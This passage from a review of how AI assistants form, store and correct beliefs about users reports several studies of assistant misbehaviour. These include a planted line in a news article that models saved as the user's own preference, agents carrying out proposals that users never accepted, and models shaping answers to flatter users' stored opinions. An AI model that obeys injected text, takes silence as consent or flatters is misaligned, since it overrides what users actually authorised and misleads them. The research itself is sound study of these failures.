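Failures caused many of these moves. In the survey, 65% of people said at least one device had failed to work as intended. A third reported connection failures, 23% said a device had misunderstood a voice command, and 21% said a device had carried out a command wrongly. Only 9% had returned a device after an error, and 11% had given up on a type of device. Most people switched to another form of control and kept using the device. One participant, who owned nearly 50 devices, would open the app to check that the heating had come on "rather than just trust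 it".

Moving between apps separates people from the information they need. One participant could see a thermostat's history in the Nest app but not in Google Home. The same person's wife couldn't change routines made in another manufacturer's app because the app tied them to a single account. Another participant had to relearn how to set up a routine every time, and relied on routines mainly in the room where the household's animals lived.

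The same separation can hide corrections from a learning system. Suppose an assistant turns off the hall light through a central hub, and someone turns it back on at the wall. If the hub doesn't record the change, the assistant gets no evidence that it was wrong. Even if the hub does record it, the assistant can't ask why at the wall switch, which has no screen. It would have to collect the override wherever it happened and ask about it later, somewhere the person could answer. The Friday user would have the same problem, because she would drag her meeting back in the calendar, while the inferred preference that led the assistant to move it is stored in the assistant's settings.

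## What people say when shown an assistant's inferences about them

A user can't correct an inference she has never seen, but showing it to her might unsettle her more than it helps. Barkhuus and Dey concluded from their 2003 study of mobile phone services that people will give up some control over software if it is useful enough. But they asked participants about the services, not about what a system had inferred about them.

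### How the Reflective Layer works

Monteiro and colleagues, who gave the example of the sick-leave email, showed people such conclusions about themselves. They built the Reflective Layer, a web tool that shows ChatGPT users what a language model can infer from their past conversations.

1. The user uploads an exported ChatGPT history. The tool takes up to 100 recent conversations and at most four of the user's messages from each.
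2. A small model extracts facts from the messages and links each fact to its source.
3. A stronger model combines related facts into inferences and gives each one a confidence score. From "works as a software engineer at Google", it might infer a salary of $180,000 to $250,000.
4. The same model scores how sensitive each inference is, considering the kind of information, the setting, whether the user would expect the inference and what harm it could do.
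5. The user browses the inferences by category, by sensitivity, or on a graph that links each one to the messages behind it.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users, aged 18 to 54, tried the tool in 90-minute video sessions. It drew an average of 411 inferences from 208 messages per person, or about two per message. Each participant explored them for 15 to 20 minutes and chose one that stood out in each of six categories: identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. The tool then added the most sensitive inference remaining in each category. Participants rated 215 inferences in all on five-point scales. The ratings don't describe a typical inference, because these were selected for being striking or sensitive.

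### Which inferences people accepted

The 18 participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and about 16% as inaccurate. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and afterwards they reported more interest (4.3) than upset (1.7). One participant compared the tool to a journal that revealed patterns they would have missed in the chat logs. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

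Mistakes caused discomfort much more often than accurate inferences did. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they rated inaccurate, compared with 15 of the 166 they rated accurate. The model often made these mistakes by treating text someone had typed for a task as a statement about that person. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the model took a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the model inferred an interest in acting. The model inferred a habit from a third participant's single request, and she wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." The Friday assistant made a similar mistake when it inferred a preference from two dental appointments.

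Participants also rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not worth the system's knowing. Twelve people objected that an inference was about a part of their life for which they didn't use ChatGPT. One, who used it mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Nine couldn't see how an inference would be useful. Five objected that an inference was too sensitive, including a participant uneasy about one connecting legal records with gender identity.

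People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprised by them. The 12 inferences that people found intrusive but expected had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising. Fifteen of the 18 participants worried about how the system could have reached such a conclusion, or what else it might work out. This is a reason to show the evidence beside the inference, but the study didn't test whether doing so reduces discomfort, because all participants could see the source messages.

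Participants were also more comfortable with inferences they found more useful, much as Barkhuus and Dey's conclusion would predict. One participant was willing to put aside "being a little creeped out" if the result saved time. It is unclear whether usefulness caused the comfort, since people who like an inference may rate it highly on everything.

### Letting software act on an inference

Participants were much less willing to let other companies use an inference than to let ChatGPT's provider use it to improve their conversations.

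| Who would use the inference | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The last row is the closest to the Friday assistant, because the examples participants saw were drafting an email and scheduling an appointment. It had the lowest ratings of the three, below even advertising. But the question combined an unfamiliar company with a new kind of use, so the ratings don't distinguish distrust of the company from distrust of the action. People might be more comfortable if the platform they already used did the scheduling. About half of the participants also found the idea of third-party tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

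An accurate inference wasn't enough to make people comfortable with an assistant acting on it. When Monteiro and colleagues modelled all the ratings together, comfort with action rose with usefulness and fell with intrusiveness and surprise, while accuracy had no clear effect of its own. Accurate inferences tended to be more useful, so accuracy may still matter indirectly. But the Friday user could agree that she likes free Fridays and still object to software that rearranges them. One participant wanted to check each action "at least initially", which would suit an assistant that asks for approval of its first few actions and less often after that.

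Participants wanted to correct or remove inferences that were wrong. Some were content for the platform to keep an accurate but private inference as long as nobody else could use it. They wanted inferences that mattered only for one task to expire. Based on these answers, Monteiro and colleagues propose that users accept or reject each inference when the system forms it. Users could then correct it, restrict it or let it expire while the system stores it, and would approve each recipient and purpose before the system shares it.

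The first of those controls would take too much time. Someone with 411 inferences would need more than an hour to review them at ten seconds each, and those inferences came from only part of that person's history. An assistant could reasonably list most of its guesses on a page that users can check when they wish, and ask for approval only before a guess changes what it does.

### What people find opaque about memory

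Commercial assistants store much of what they know about a user as memories, short notes that they retrieve in later conversations. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about such features, mainly ChatGPT's. The participants, most of them students, disagreed about what memory was. Some thought it lasted only until they closed the chat. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data, or that the model selected and summarised points to keep, which is closest to how ChatGPT worked. Several said they didn't know, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

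These beliefs affect what people disclose. Someone who expects a chat to vanish may mention an illness that the assistant then keeps.

People couldn't tell which memories had shaped an answer. One interviewee complained that ChatGPT showed each memory update but "won't tell you which memory was used". Another doubted that deleting a memory removed it from the company's database. Interviewees also wanted to know what the system had inferred about them and how confident it was, and to be able to delete those inferences.

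The interviewees also wanted to decide whether to keep a new memory, learn which old one it had replaced, edit it, and set a time for its deletion. One wanted a warning icon when new information conflicted with old, and a chance to accept or refuse the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a new memory pending until the user approves, edits or rejects it, and treating significant inferences as hypotheses for the user to confirm. But the interviewees didn't all want the same amount of control. One wanted to write the memories without the model summarizing anything, while another wanted no memory at all.

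Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* and found that most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them. This seems at odds with the curiosity of the Reflective Layer's 18 volunteers. One explanation is that people who agree to upload their chats to a research tool expect to see inferences, whereas people looking at ChatGPT's memory discover what a company has already kept. The volunteers were also very familiar with AI. An assistant's ordinary users may therefore react less calmly than they did.

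According to Columbia Journalism Review, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit instruction to remember something. Dash and colleagues also designed a tool that warns people when a message is likely to lead to a sensitive memory and suggests a different wording. The tool could protect what people type, but it couldn't help the Friday user, because the assistant inferred her preference from two clicks in her calendar.

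### When people misjudge their own reasons

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with simply asking people for their preferences and following the answers, an approach the interviews might suggest. The researchers asked 50 people who regularly handled work email to compare pairs of scenarios from a project manager's life and choose the email they would rather have AI draft. The 16 scenarios varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Each person made 15 comparisons and later ranked the four factors by importance.

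People ranked urgency first, but it had no overall relationship with which email they chose. Only the effort of replying clearly predicted their choices. To see how much this mismatch would matter to a designer, Lai and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the factors to predict those choices.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
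| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

A designer who followed people's rankings would therefore have done slightly worse than one who ignored them, but the differences are small. Weights based on choices predicted only about 27 more of the 750 comparisons than weights based on rankings, and they had an advantage because the researchers derived them from those same comparisons. All three methods did better than always guessing the more common answer, which would have been right 55.2% of the time.

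The rankings were also less wrong than the weights make them look. On average, people ranked urgency at 2.06 and effort at 2.18, nearly a tie, yet the ranking-based weights gave urgency a third more influence. Urgency may also have mattered more in some situations than in others, which an average can't show. People seemed keener on AI help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was new, though this pattern wasn't statistically reliable. Someone who says "I want help when it's urgent" could be leaving out the condition that the request is routine.

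The change in people's explanations is better evidence of misjudgment. Immediately after a choice, they mentioned urgency in 20% of their reasons and the complexity of the reply in 15%. At the end, 66% of people mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort. People gave more reasons at the end, so both figures would have risen anyway, but urgency rose more. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember because they are stressful, and that meeting a deadline sounds more professional than avoiding hard work. An assistant that asks users why they reversed an action should therefore do so soon afterwards.

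### Asking for corrections that people can give

Lai and colleagues recommend that assistants learn more from behaviour, such as which suggestions people accept, than from settings pages. Their result supports this for statements that describe the speaker's own tendencies. For example, a record of a user's choices can show that she is mistaken when she says "I want help when an email is urgent". No record of her behaviour could make "Don't move my Friday meetings" false, because it is an instruction. An assistant might predict from her calendar that she would enjoy a free Friday, but she has still told it not to move the meetings.

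*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the same distinction to personal data, warning that a predicted preference is not consent to collect, keep or disclose that data.

People can therefore have the final say about what an assistant does and still be poor at describing the rule behind their choices. Suppose the Friday user drags her meeting back and, when the assistant asks why, says it was urgent. The assistant then stops moving urgent Friday meetings. But her calendar might show that she keeps meetings with her own team, urgent or not. In that case, the new rule would move a routine team meeting that she wanted to attend.

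The assistant could ask about particular meetings instead. Her record might fit two rules equally well, one that she avoids Friday meetings called by other teams and another that she avoids Friday meetings after three o'clock. Only the second rule would move her own team's meeting at half past three, so the assistant could ask, "Should this one stay on Friday?" The question is easy to answer, and her answer eliminates one of the rules. Before adopting the other, the assistant could list the meetings that rule would have moved last month and let her strike out any mistakes.

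This method is also limited because the people in the email study chose between imaginary emails and might have chosen differently with real ones. Behaviour can also conflict with a person's aims, as it did when Californian households overrode the energy-saving schedules they had programmed. If the Friday user says she wants to stop accepting late meetings, her record of accepting them is no reason to ignore her.

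### What a memory entry should show

An editable memory is a list of stored beliefs that the user can read, change and delete. A good entry for the belief about Fridays might look like this.

| Part of the entry | What the Friday user would see |
|---|---|
| Claim | You prefer no meetings on Fridays. The assistant inferred this; you did not state it. |
| Source | You declined two Friday invitations, with a link to each |
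| Confidence | Low: two observations, no confirmation |
| Use | Moved one meeting and emailed its attendees; due to move another next Friday |
| Expiry | Lapses in two months unless you confirm it |
| Edit | Change the claim, for example to "no Friday meetings after three o'clock" |
| Delete | Next Friday's meeting will stay. Meetings already moved will not return. |

The source lets her recognise the dental appointments. Participants used the Reflective Layer's evidence similarly, to tell whether the model had misread a real message or made something up. The confidence line gives the number of observations because a percentage may be badly calibrated. The record of uses addresses the complaint that ChatGPT didn't reveal which memory it had used, and it would also help her find the email that still needs a follow-up. The last line keeps correcting the model separate from undoing an action,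 though only testing can establish whether a deletion reliably changes an assistant's later behaviour.

In 2026, OpenAI expanded dreaming, a background process that combines information from many ChatGPT conversations and revises it over time. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* gives OpenAI's example of a note about going to Singapore in July, which changes to the past tense after the trip. ChatGPT's memory page shows users a summary arranged by topics such as work and travel, and The Decoder reports that they can respond to an entry with "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again". The second option could mislead someone who wants ChatGPT to stop using a belief, since its wording refers only to mentioning it.

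According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not include everything ChatGPT remembers, so a user who finds no mistakes in it can't be sure that ChatGPT's memory has none. Knowing where a memory came from also matters more as ChatGPT draws on more sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail, so something ChatGPT remembers about a user could come from an email that somebody else wrote.

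### Whether people would keep checking

Everyone in these studies looked at inferences or memories because a researcher had asked them to. Participants in The Reflective Layer saw theirs for the first time, in a paid session, and faced no consequences for leaving mistakes uncorrected. Their interest might fade with repeated visits. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees were describing controls for a feature they hardly used, and one had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

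ChatGPT's earlier list of saved memories suggests that upkeep is a problem. Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that the list often became stale and "relied on users to manually manage updates". Entries could also contradict each other, such as one about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. OpenAI had a reason to stress these faults because it was explaining why it had built a replacement, but the Nest owners also stopped checking their schedules.

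A field study could measure how well an editable memory page works when no one prompts people to use it. Researchers would give people an assistant with such a page, leave them alone for several months, and record how often they opened it and what they changed. At the end, participants would go through every entry with a researcher and mark the wrong ones. The measure would be the share of those mistakes that they had already corrected. Interviews can identify the controls people want, but they can't measure that share.

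### The case for requiring editable memory

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators require agents to have memories that users can inspect and edit. It examines 22 systems and identifies six features of agent interfaces that the law could cover, including editable memory. Several countries already regulate interfaces in this way, for example by requiring a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails.

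Feng and colleagues argue that an agent may hold private details its user doesn't want it to consider, or wrong inferences that only the user would recognise. Developers already have some reason to let users edit this information, because editing makes a product easier to use. But they could remove the feature for convenience, under market pressure, or because a design without it did better in an A/B test. They could also bury it in a settings menu, so Feng and colleagues want rules about how many clicks it takes to reach.

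They also advise regulators to start with features that developers have the least reason to provide voluntarily. By that test, a basic memory page is a low priority, since ChatGPT has one. A complete account of the inferences that can trigger an action, with their sources and uses, is a higher priority. A company might well prefer to leave it out because it could expose embarrassing guesses and lead people to switch features off. Limiting the requirement to inferences that can trigger an action would also spare users a list of several hundred entries.

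A page listing the assistant's inferences can help people even if they don't browse it regularly, as many probably won't. Households with the Squid heating application looked at its explanations when something seemed wrong. If every notice of an action links to the inference behind it, a user whose meeting was moved can go straight from the notice to the right entry.

A badly designed requirement could still do harm. Feng and colleagues call for tests of how such rules affect users, drawing on experience with privacy law and manipulative interfaces. If a law required assistants to ask users to approve every new inference, people would probably learn to click "accept" without reading, as many do with cookie notices. The assistant would then have a record of users consenting to inferences they had never considered.

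## How a mistaken model of a user persists

If most people rarely open the page that lists an assistant's beliefs about them, a wrong belief will last until the assistant revises it. Assistants revise their beliefs as evidence arrives, but much of that evidence is how the user responds to the assistant's own actions, and a mistaken belief can shape those responses so that they seem to confirm it.

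### How assistants store preferences

*Deep Personalization* describes Coco, a desktop assistant that keeps its user model as short pieces of text.

1. A language model watches the screen and writes dated notes on what the user is doing and probably intends.
2. From time to time, the model looks for patterns in these notes and writes each one as a proposition about the user, linked to the notes that support it.
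3. Before saving a new proposition, Coco retrieves the most similar ones it already holds and decides whether to add an entry or revise an old one.
4. When it next considers offering help, it reads its latest notes and the propositions most relevant to them.

Mem0, a widely used memory system, handles conversations similarly. It extracts facts from each exchange, compares them with similar stored entries, and adds, updates or deletes entries (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*).

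In such a system, "she wants Fridays free" would be one line of text linked to two declined meetings. But the system searches for similar entries, and an email confirming a dental appointment doesn't look much like that line, so the system may never compare the two.

Coco also learns when to offer help. It counts an offer as a success if the user engages with it and as a mistake if the user rejects it. Its designers saw that these signals alone could teach it to offer less and less, because an assistant that stays silent gets no feedback. Coco therefore also reviews the times it stayed silent for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating the same operation. According to the paper, these signs indicate possible opportunities to help but don't confirm the user's preferences.

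Ten people used Coco for a week, and its F1 score for well-timed offers rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The propositions about the participants stayed on their own computers, so the study doesn't show how many of those propositions were true.

Some stored preferences don't come from the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models summarised a local news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Every time, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line as the user's own preference for short answers, and Gemini's median answer then fell from 482 words to 4.

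### Starting from simulated people

An assistant has no history with a new user, so it must base its first guesses about her on something else. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* uses simulated people. Language models played 1,000 characters drawn from a pool matched to census data. The characters went through a week of daily activities and expressed preferences about an assistant's timing, tone and independence. The assistant learned general patterns from them, then adapted to each real user from feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the adapted assistant's responses, and their trust in it grew over several sessions.

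A guess about people like the user could become a belief about her. If 70% of simulated people in the Friday user's line of work want Fridays free, the assistant could start 70% sure that she does too, before she has declined anything. The figure may be wrong for real people in that job, because simulated behaviour depends on the model, the character descriptions and the prompts. Unless the entry records where the 70% came from, it looks the same as an entry based on her own calendar.

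Errors of this kind may affect some users more than others. *Deep Personalization* also tested Coco on four simulated personas, with a language model deciding when each would want help. One version of Coco, built on a model with 9 billion parameters, adapted by rewriting its own instructions. Its F1 score rose from 0.04 to 0.52 for a persona that liked automation and from 0.14 to 0.81 for an eager, hands-on one. The score improved least for the two personas that wanted the least help, staying at 0.39 for one that wanted help only when stuck and rising from 0.18 to 0.21 for a reserved one. This version also learned to speak up more, and its average false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%.

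### How silence can strengthen a false belief

In this example with invented numbers, an assistant is 70% sure that its user wants Fridays free, but she doesn't. It moves one Friday meeting a week and updates its belief based on whether she reverses the move. It assumes that people reverse 80% of unwanted moves and 5% of wanted ones. But she reverses only 30% of unwanted moves, because she doesn't notice most of them.

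The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because each new piece of evidence then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 70% has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The first column of figures is for the assistant as described, and the second is for one that assumes the true reversal rate of 30%.

| | Assumes 80% | Assumes 30% |
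|---|---|---|
| Change if she leaves a move alone | ln(0.95/0.20) = +1.56 | ln(0.95/0.70) = +0.31 |
| Change if she reverses it | ln(0.05/0.80) = −2.77 | ln(0.05/0.30) = −1.79 |
| Average change per move | 0.7 × 1.56 − 0.3 × 2.77 = +0.26 | 0.7 × 0.31 − 0.3 × 1.79 = −0.32 |
| Log-odds after ten average moves | 0.85 + 2.59 = 3.44 | 0.85 − 3.24 = −2.39 |
| Confidence in the false belief | 97% | 8% |

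The user reverses three moves in ten in both columns. The first assistant becomes nearly certain of something false because it gives too much weight to the seven moves she left alone.

With only ten moves, the result depends partly on chance. If she reversed four of them, the first assistant's confidence would fall to 29%, but about 65% of users like her would reverse three or fewer, leaving its confidence at 97% or higher. Over a longer run, chance matters less, and the false belief grows if the user reverses less than about 36% of unwanted moves. For the assistant that assumes 30%, the threshold is about 15%.

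The cautious assumption also makes an assistant slower to learn true preferences. If the user really wanted Fridays free, the first assistant would typically need two moves to go from 70% to 97% confidence, and the second would need about 13.

Chen and colleagues found that real agents make a cruder version of this mistake. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. In one version of the history the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. Across four small, inexpensive models and six ways of supplying the history, agents got both cases right in at most 23% of pairs.

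The stored records help explain why. Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete personal agents, kept some of the ignored proposals in memory and recorded 86% to 100% of those as confirmed information or facts about the user. Turning memory on made both agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out proposals the user had never accepted. The histories were synthetic, and larger models may do better. But silence is common in real use. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, users didn't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals at all.

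### Other ways a false belief survives

An assistant that declines every Friday invitation as it arrives never sees its user accept one, so it misses evidence that could correct its belief about the user. *Remembered as Brief* found a less visible version of this problem. When a model had written itself a note that the user liked short answers, its answers left out critical information, and 75% to 94% of the omissions came with no warning. A user who doesn't know that something is missing has no reason to ask for longer answers.

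An assistant can treat an exception as a habit, as the Nest owner found after his daughter's visit. *Deep Personalization* warns that continual adaptation may fit passing behaviour too closely. People's choices can also change within days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 51 of 75 comparisons. An assistant that infers a preference from one choice will often record a preference that the person wouldn't show again that week.

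*TRANSMEM* (2026), a memory system for evolving preferences, checks for a change in preferences only after several messages suggest one. This helps it avoid mistaking one odd week for a lasting change, but also delays its recognition of real changes.

Even a correct belief about a user becomes false when the user's preference changes. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such changes with simulated users. Forty users gave a robot household and office tasks, and 20 shopped online. The researchers changed the users' preferences after the agents had learned them.

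One agent could ask questions before acting but received no corrections afterwards. Once it had written confident notes, it no longer detected ambiguity and stopped asking. After the change and a further period of learning, it completed 35.7% of the robot tasks correctly, fewer than the 44.8% completed by an agent with no memory. An agent that learned from corrections completed 68.3%, and one that also asked questions completed 68.8%. In shopping, the agent that could only ask did better than the one without memory (56.0% against 27.0%), but worse than the agents that received corrections.

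Liang and colleagues also proved that if a user's preferences change K times and an agent learns from its first mistake after each change, the number of mistakes it makes is proportional to K, however long it runs. An agent that never receives corrections keeps making mistakes. The proof depends on the user correcting the first mistake each time. A user who corrects only 30% of mistakes would see an average of 3.3 mistakes after each change before the agent learned anything.

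### Memories that have gone out of date

People rarely point out that something they once said is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says she cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. She never says she has stopped cycling, but an assistant planning her commute should infer that she has.

The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, all checked by human experts and embedded in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In half of them, the new information concerns the same fact as the old, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one part of life undermines a belief about another. Each scenario has three tests. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is a request that assumes it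 does, such as "Since I ride every day, can you write me a maintenance plan?" The third is an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, that mentions neither fact.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
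| GPT-4o mini with Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about the best assistants now on sale. The pattern of failure is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as out of date when asked directly, but answered as if it were still true when a question assumed it was.

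LightMem, a memory system, can fail to update an outdated entry even after retrieving it. When new evidence arrived, it retrieved the outdated entry for comparison in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, and when a question was based on the old fact, LightMem usually ranked the old entry first.

CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, makes this decision when it stores the new information. It checks the same topic and related parts of the user's life, so when the user moves house, it also reconsiders the commute. It then keeps each old entry, marks it as stale, replaces it, or records that the current state is unknown. This approach greatly improved its responses to direct questions and false assumptions, but it scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. Those requests are the closest to a proactive assistant's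 work, because nobody asks the assistant whether its belief is still true before it moves a meeting.

Many such changes happen in a person's life at once. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that simulates ten people over a week, a month and a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 conversations and 1,171 changes to what an assistant should remember per person, and 37% of those changes are updates or deletions. Its test questions include recommending a film to someone who has grown tired of a director they used to like.

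Most memory tests give full marks to an answer that contains the right facts, even if it also relies on an outdated one. Memora subtracts a penalty for using the outdated fact. Suppose a good answer needs three current facts and must leave out an old one. An answer that uses all four earns 1 point for the current facts and loses 0.25 because one of the four is outdated, so it scores 0.75. Uddin and colleagues found that four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often reused outdated memories, and that six memory systems offered only marginal improvements.

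### True memories in the wrong place

Even an accurate, current memory can mislead an assistant that applies it too widely. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 samples, each pairing a set of memories about a user with a new question. In 200 samples, the test was whether a memory from one part of the user's life would affect an unrelated answer, such as a memory about schooling affecting an answer about health. Another 200 tested sycophancy, meaning whether a model would bend an objective answer to suit the user's stored opinions or self-image. In the remaining 100, the model needed the memories to answer well.

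The median model failed 53% of the leakage samples, about 98% of the flattery samples and 16.5% of the samples where memory was useful. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage (4%) and flattery (59%) but missed useful memories more often than most other commercial models.

These rates overstate how often the problems occur in ordinary conversation. The researchers used an automated search to find samples that made models fail, and counted a leakage or flattery sample as failed if any of three answers was bad. Still, flattery can entrench a mistaken belief. If an assistant has wrongly recorded that its user is an expert investor and agrees with her plans for that reason, she has less reason to question either the plans or the record.

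### Deleting old entries or dating them

When new information contradicts an old entry, Mem0 can delete the old one. Zhang and Wang (2026) object in *TSUBASA* that this erases the history of a preference and the reasons it changed. Their system merges the old and new entries into a dated statement, "previously preferred X, but as of this date prefers Y". *TRANSMEM* stores each change as a separate record, with the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change, and the date the new one takes effect.

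A dated record also helps when the old belief was never true. Suppose the Friday user deletes "she wants Fridays free" but the two declined meetings stay in her calendar. The assistant could draw the same conclusion from them the next time it looks for patterns. A dated record that she rejected the inference would give the assistant a reason not to make it again.

The test results favour dated records only modestly. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the version of Zhang and Wang's system that merges entries had an overall F1 score of 44.7, against 30.6 for Mem0. But a version that accumulated entries without revising them scored 45.2, so merging can't explain the advantage over Mem0. Merging did help with questions about time, scoring 42.2 out of 100 with a language-model judge, against 33.7 for accumulation. On a benchmark of changing preferences, *TRANSMEM* answered 69.3% of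 questions correctly with its larger model, against 64.0% for Mem0 and 64.4% for the best rival system. These systems differ in many ways besides deletion, so neither comparison isolates the effect of deletion.

Keeping history also conflicts with some people's reasons for deleting an entry. Someone who removes a guess about her health probably doesn't want a note that the assistant once made it. The assistant could instead store a general instruction to infer nothing about her health, which would prevent the guess from returning and leave no record of it.

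### Remedies that researchers have tested

Chen and colleagues tested a way to stop agents from treating silence as consent. Their Grounding Layer keeps a ledger that records each proposed arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and when it applies. Before any consequential action, the system applies fixed rules to the ledger and can consult the original conversation. With one memory system, the layer cut unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for a DeepSeek model and from 44% to 8% for a Qwen model. The DeepSeek agent still distinguished accepted proposals from ignored ones in only 36% of pairs, and the Qwen agent in only 51%, partly because an agent that asks too often also fails the test.

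The ledger deals with permission, but an assistant also has to decide what to infer about a preference from a user's silence. It should not ignore silence altogether, because its confidence in the preference could then only fall. In the illustration, one accidental reversal would lower its confidence in a true belief from 70% to 13%, and that confidence would not recover no matter how many weeks the user was content.

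It would be better to count silence only when the user has seen the action. If the Friday user reverses 80% of the unwanted moves she notices, her overall reversal rate of 30% means she notices three in eight. An assistant that updated only on the moves she noticed would shift its estimate towards the truth by an average of 0.71 per unwanted move (3/8 × (0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56)), instead of away from it by 0.26. It would need a reliable sign that she had noticed, and an opened notification is only a rough one.

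Scoping a preference means limiting it to the contexts where it applies. One of Liang and colleagues' simulated users generally likes cola but prefers tea when she is sleepy, so a note containing only "likes cola" will be wrong at those times. Chen and colleagues found that agents were poor at respecting such limits even when the user had stated them. Without the ledger, agents both acted inside the agreed limits and asked outside them in at most 43% of pairs.

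Pulipaka and colleagues tried to filter out irrelevant memories by giving the assistant only those worded closely enough to the question. The strictest filter cut leakage failures from 50% to 0% and flattery from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures on samples that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, leakage failures fell to 31%, flattery barely changed, and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

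Real users also seem to prefer assistants that use memories sparingly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 people compare answers to their own questions, written with and without their memories. When the model was told to use memories only where they would clearly improve the answer, 43.3% of judgments favoured the answer with memory and 40.6% the one without. When it was told to use memories wherever possible, 34.6% favoured the answer with memory and 49.3% the one without. Automatic judges chose the answers with memory much more often than the participants did, so a company that relies on such judges could make its assistant apply stored preferences too freely.

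### Expiry dates and occasional questions

There is less evidence for letting inferred beliefs expire. The researchers who followed Nest owners suggested it for heating schedules, and ChatGPT users wanted it for inferences that mattered only for one task, but neither group tested it. The illustration suggests that gradual fading would not be enough. If the assistant's log-odds shrank by 10% before each weekly move, its confidence in the false belief would still settle at about 93%, where each week's loss cancels the gain. Having the belief lapse on a fixed date would work better, provided the assistant also discards the evidence its own actions created. Otherwise it could form the same belief again the next day from two months of Fridays that it had cleared itself.

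When the assistant asks a user whether a belief still holds, her answer also has to override the accumulated evidence. Suppose the assistant is 97% sure that she wants Fridays free, and assumes that people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If it treats her "no" as one more observation, it subtracts ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, from log-odds of 3.44. After she has said that she doesn't want Fridays free, it would still be 62% sure that she does.

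Liang and colleagues' agent stopped asking questions because it was confident, and an assistant whose false belief has grown to 97% would stop for the same reason. The assistant should therefore ask on a schedule, such as after every tenth action based on the same belief, however confident it is. Liang and colleagues tested only questions prompted by uncertainty, not scheduled ones, and their simulated users never tired of answering.

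The assistant could also leave some Fridays alone and watch what the user does. As in the first Friday example, suppose people who want Fridays free decline 80% of Friday invitations and everyone else declines 20%. Each Friday it left alone would then move the assistant's belief towards the truth by 0.83 on average. Leaving one Friday in four alone would roughly cancel the drift from its other moves, and leaving one in three alone would slowly reverse it. But a user who wants Fridays free would have to deal with those invitations herself, and she might reasonably prefer to answer a question every few months.

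## What can be undone, and how

After the Friday user corrects the assistant's belief about her, she still has to deal with the moved meeting and the email to six colleagues. How much she can reverse depends on what each action changed, who else saw the change, and what the assistant saved beforehand.

### Classes of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's beliefs from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always return the beliefs to an earlier state because they are data. The paper sorts actions that change the world into four classes.

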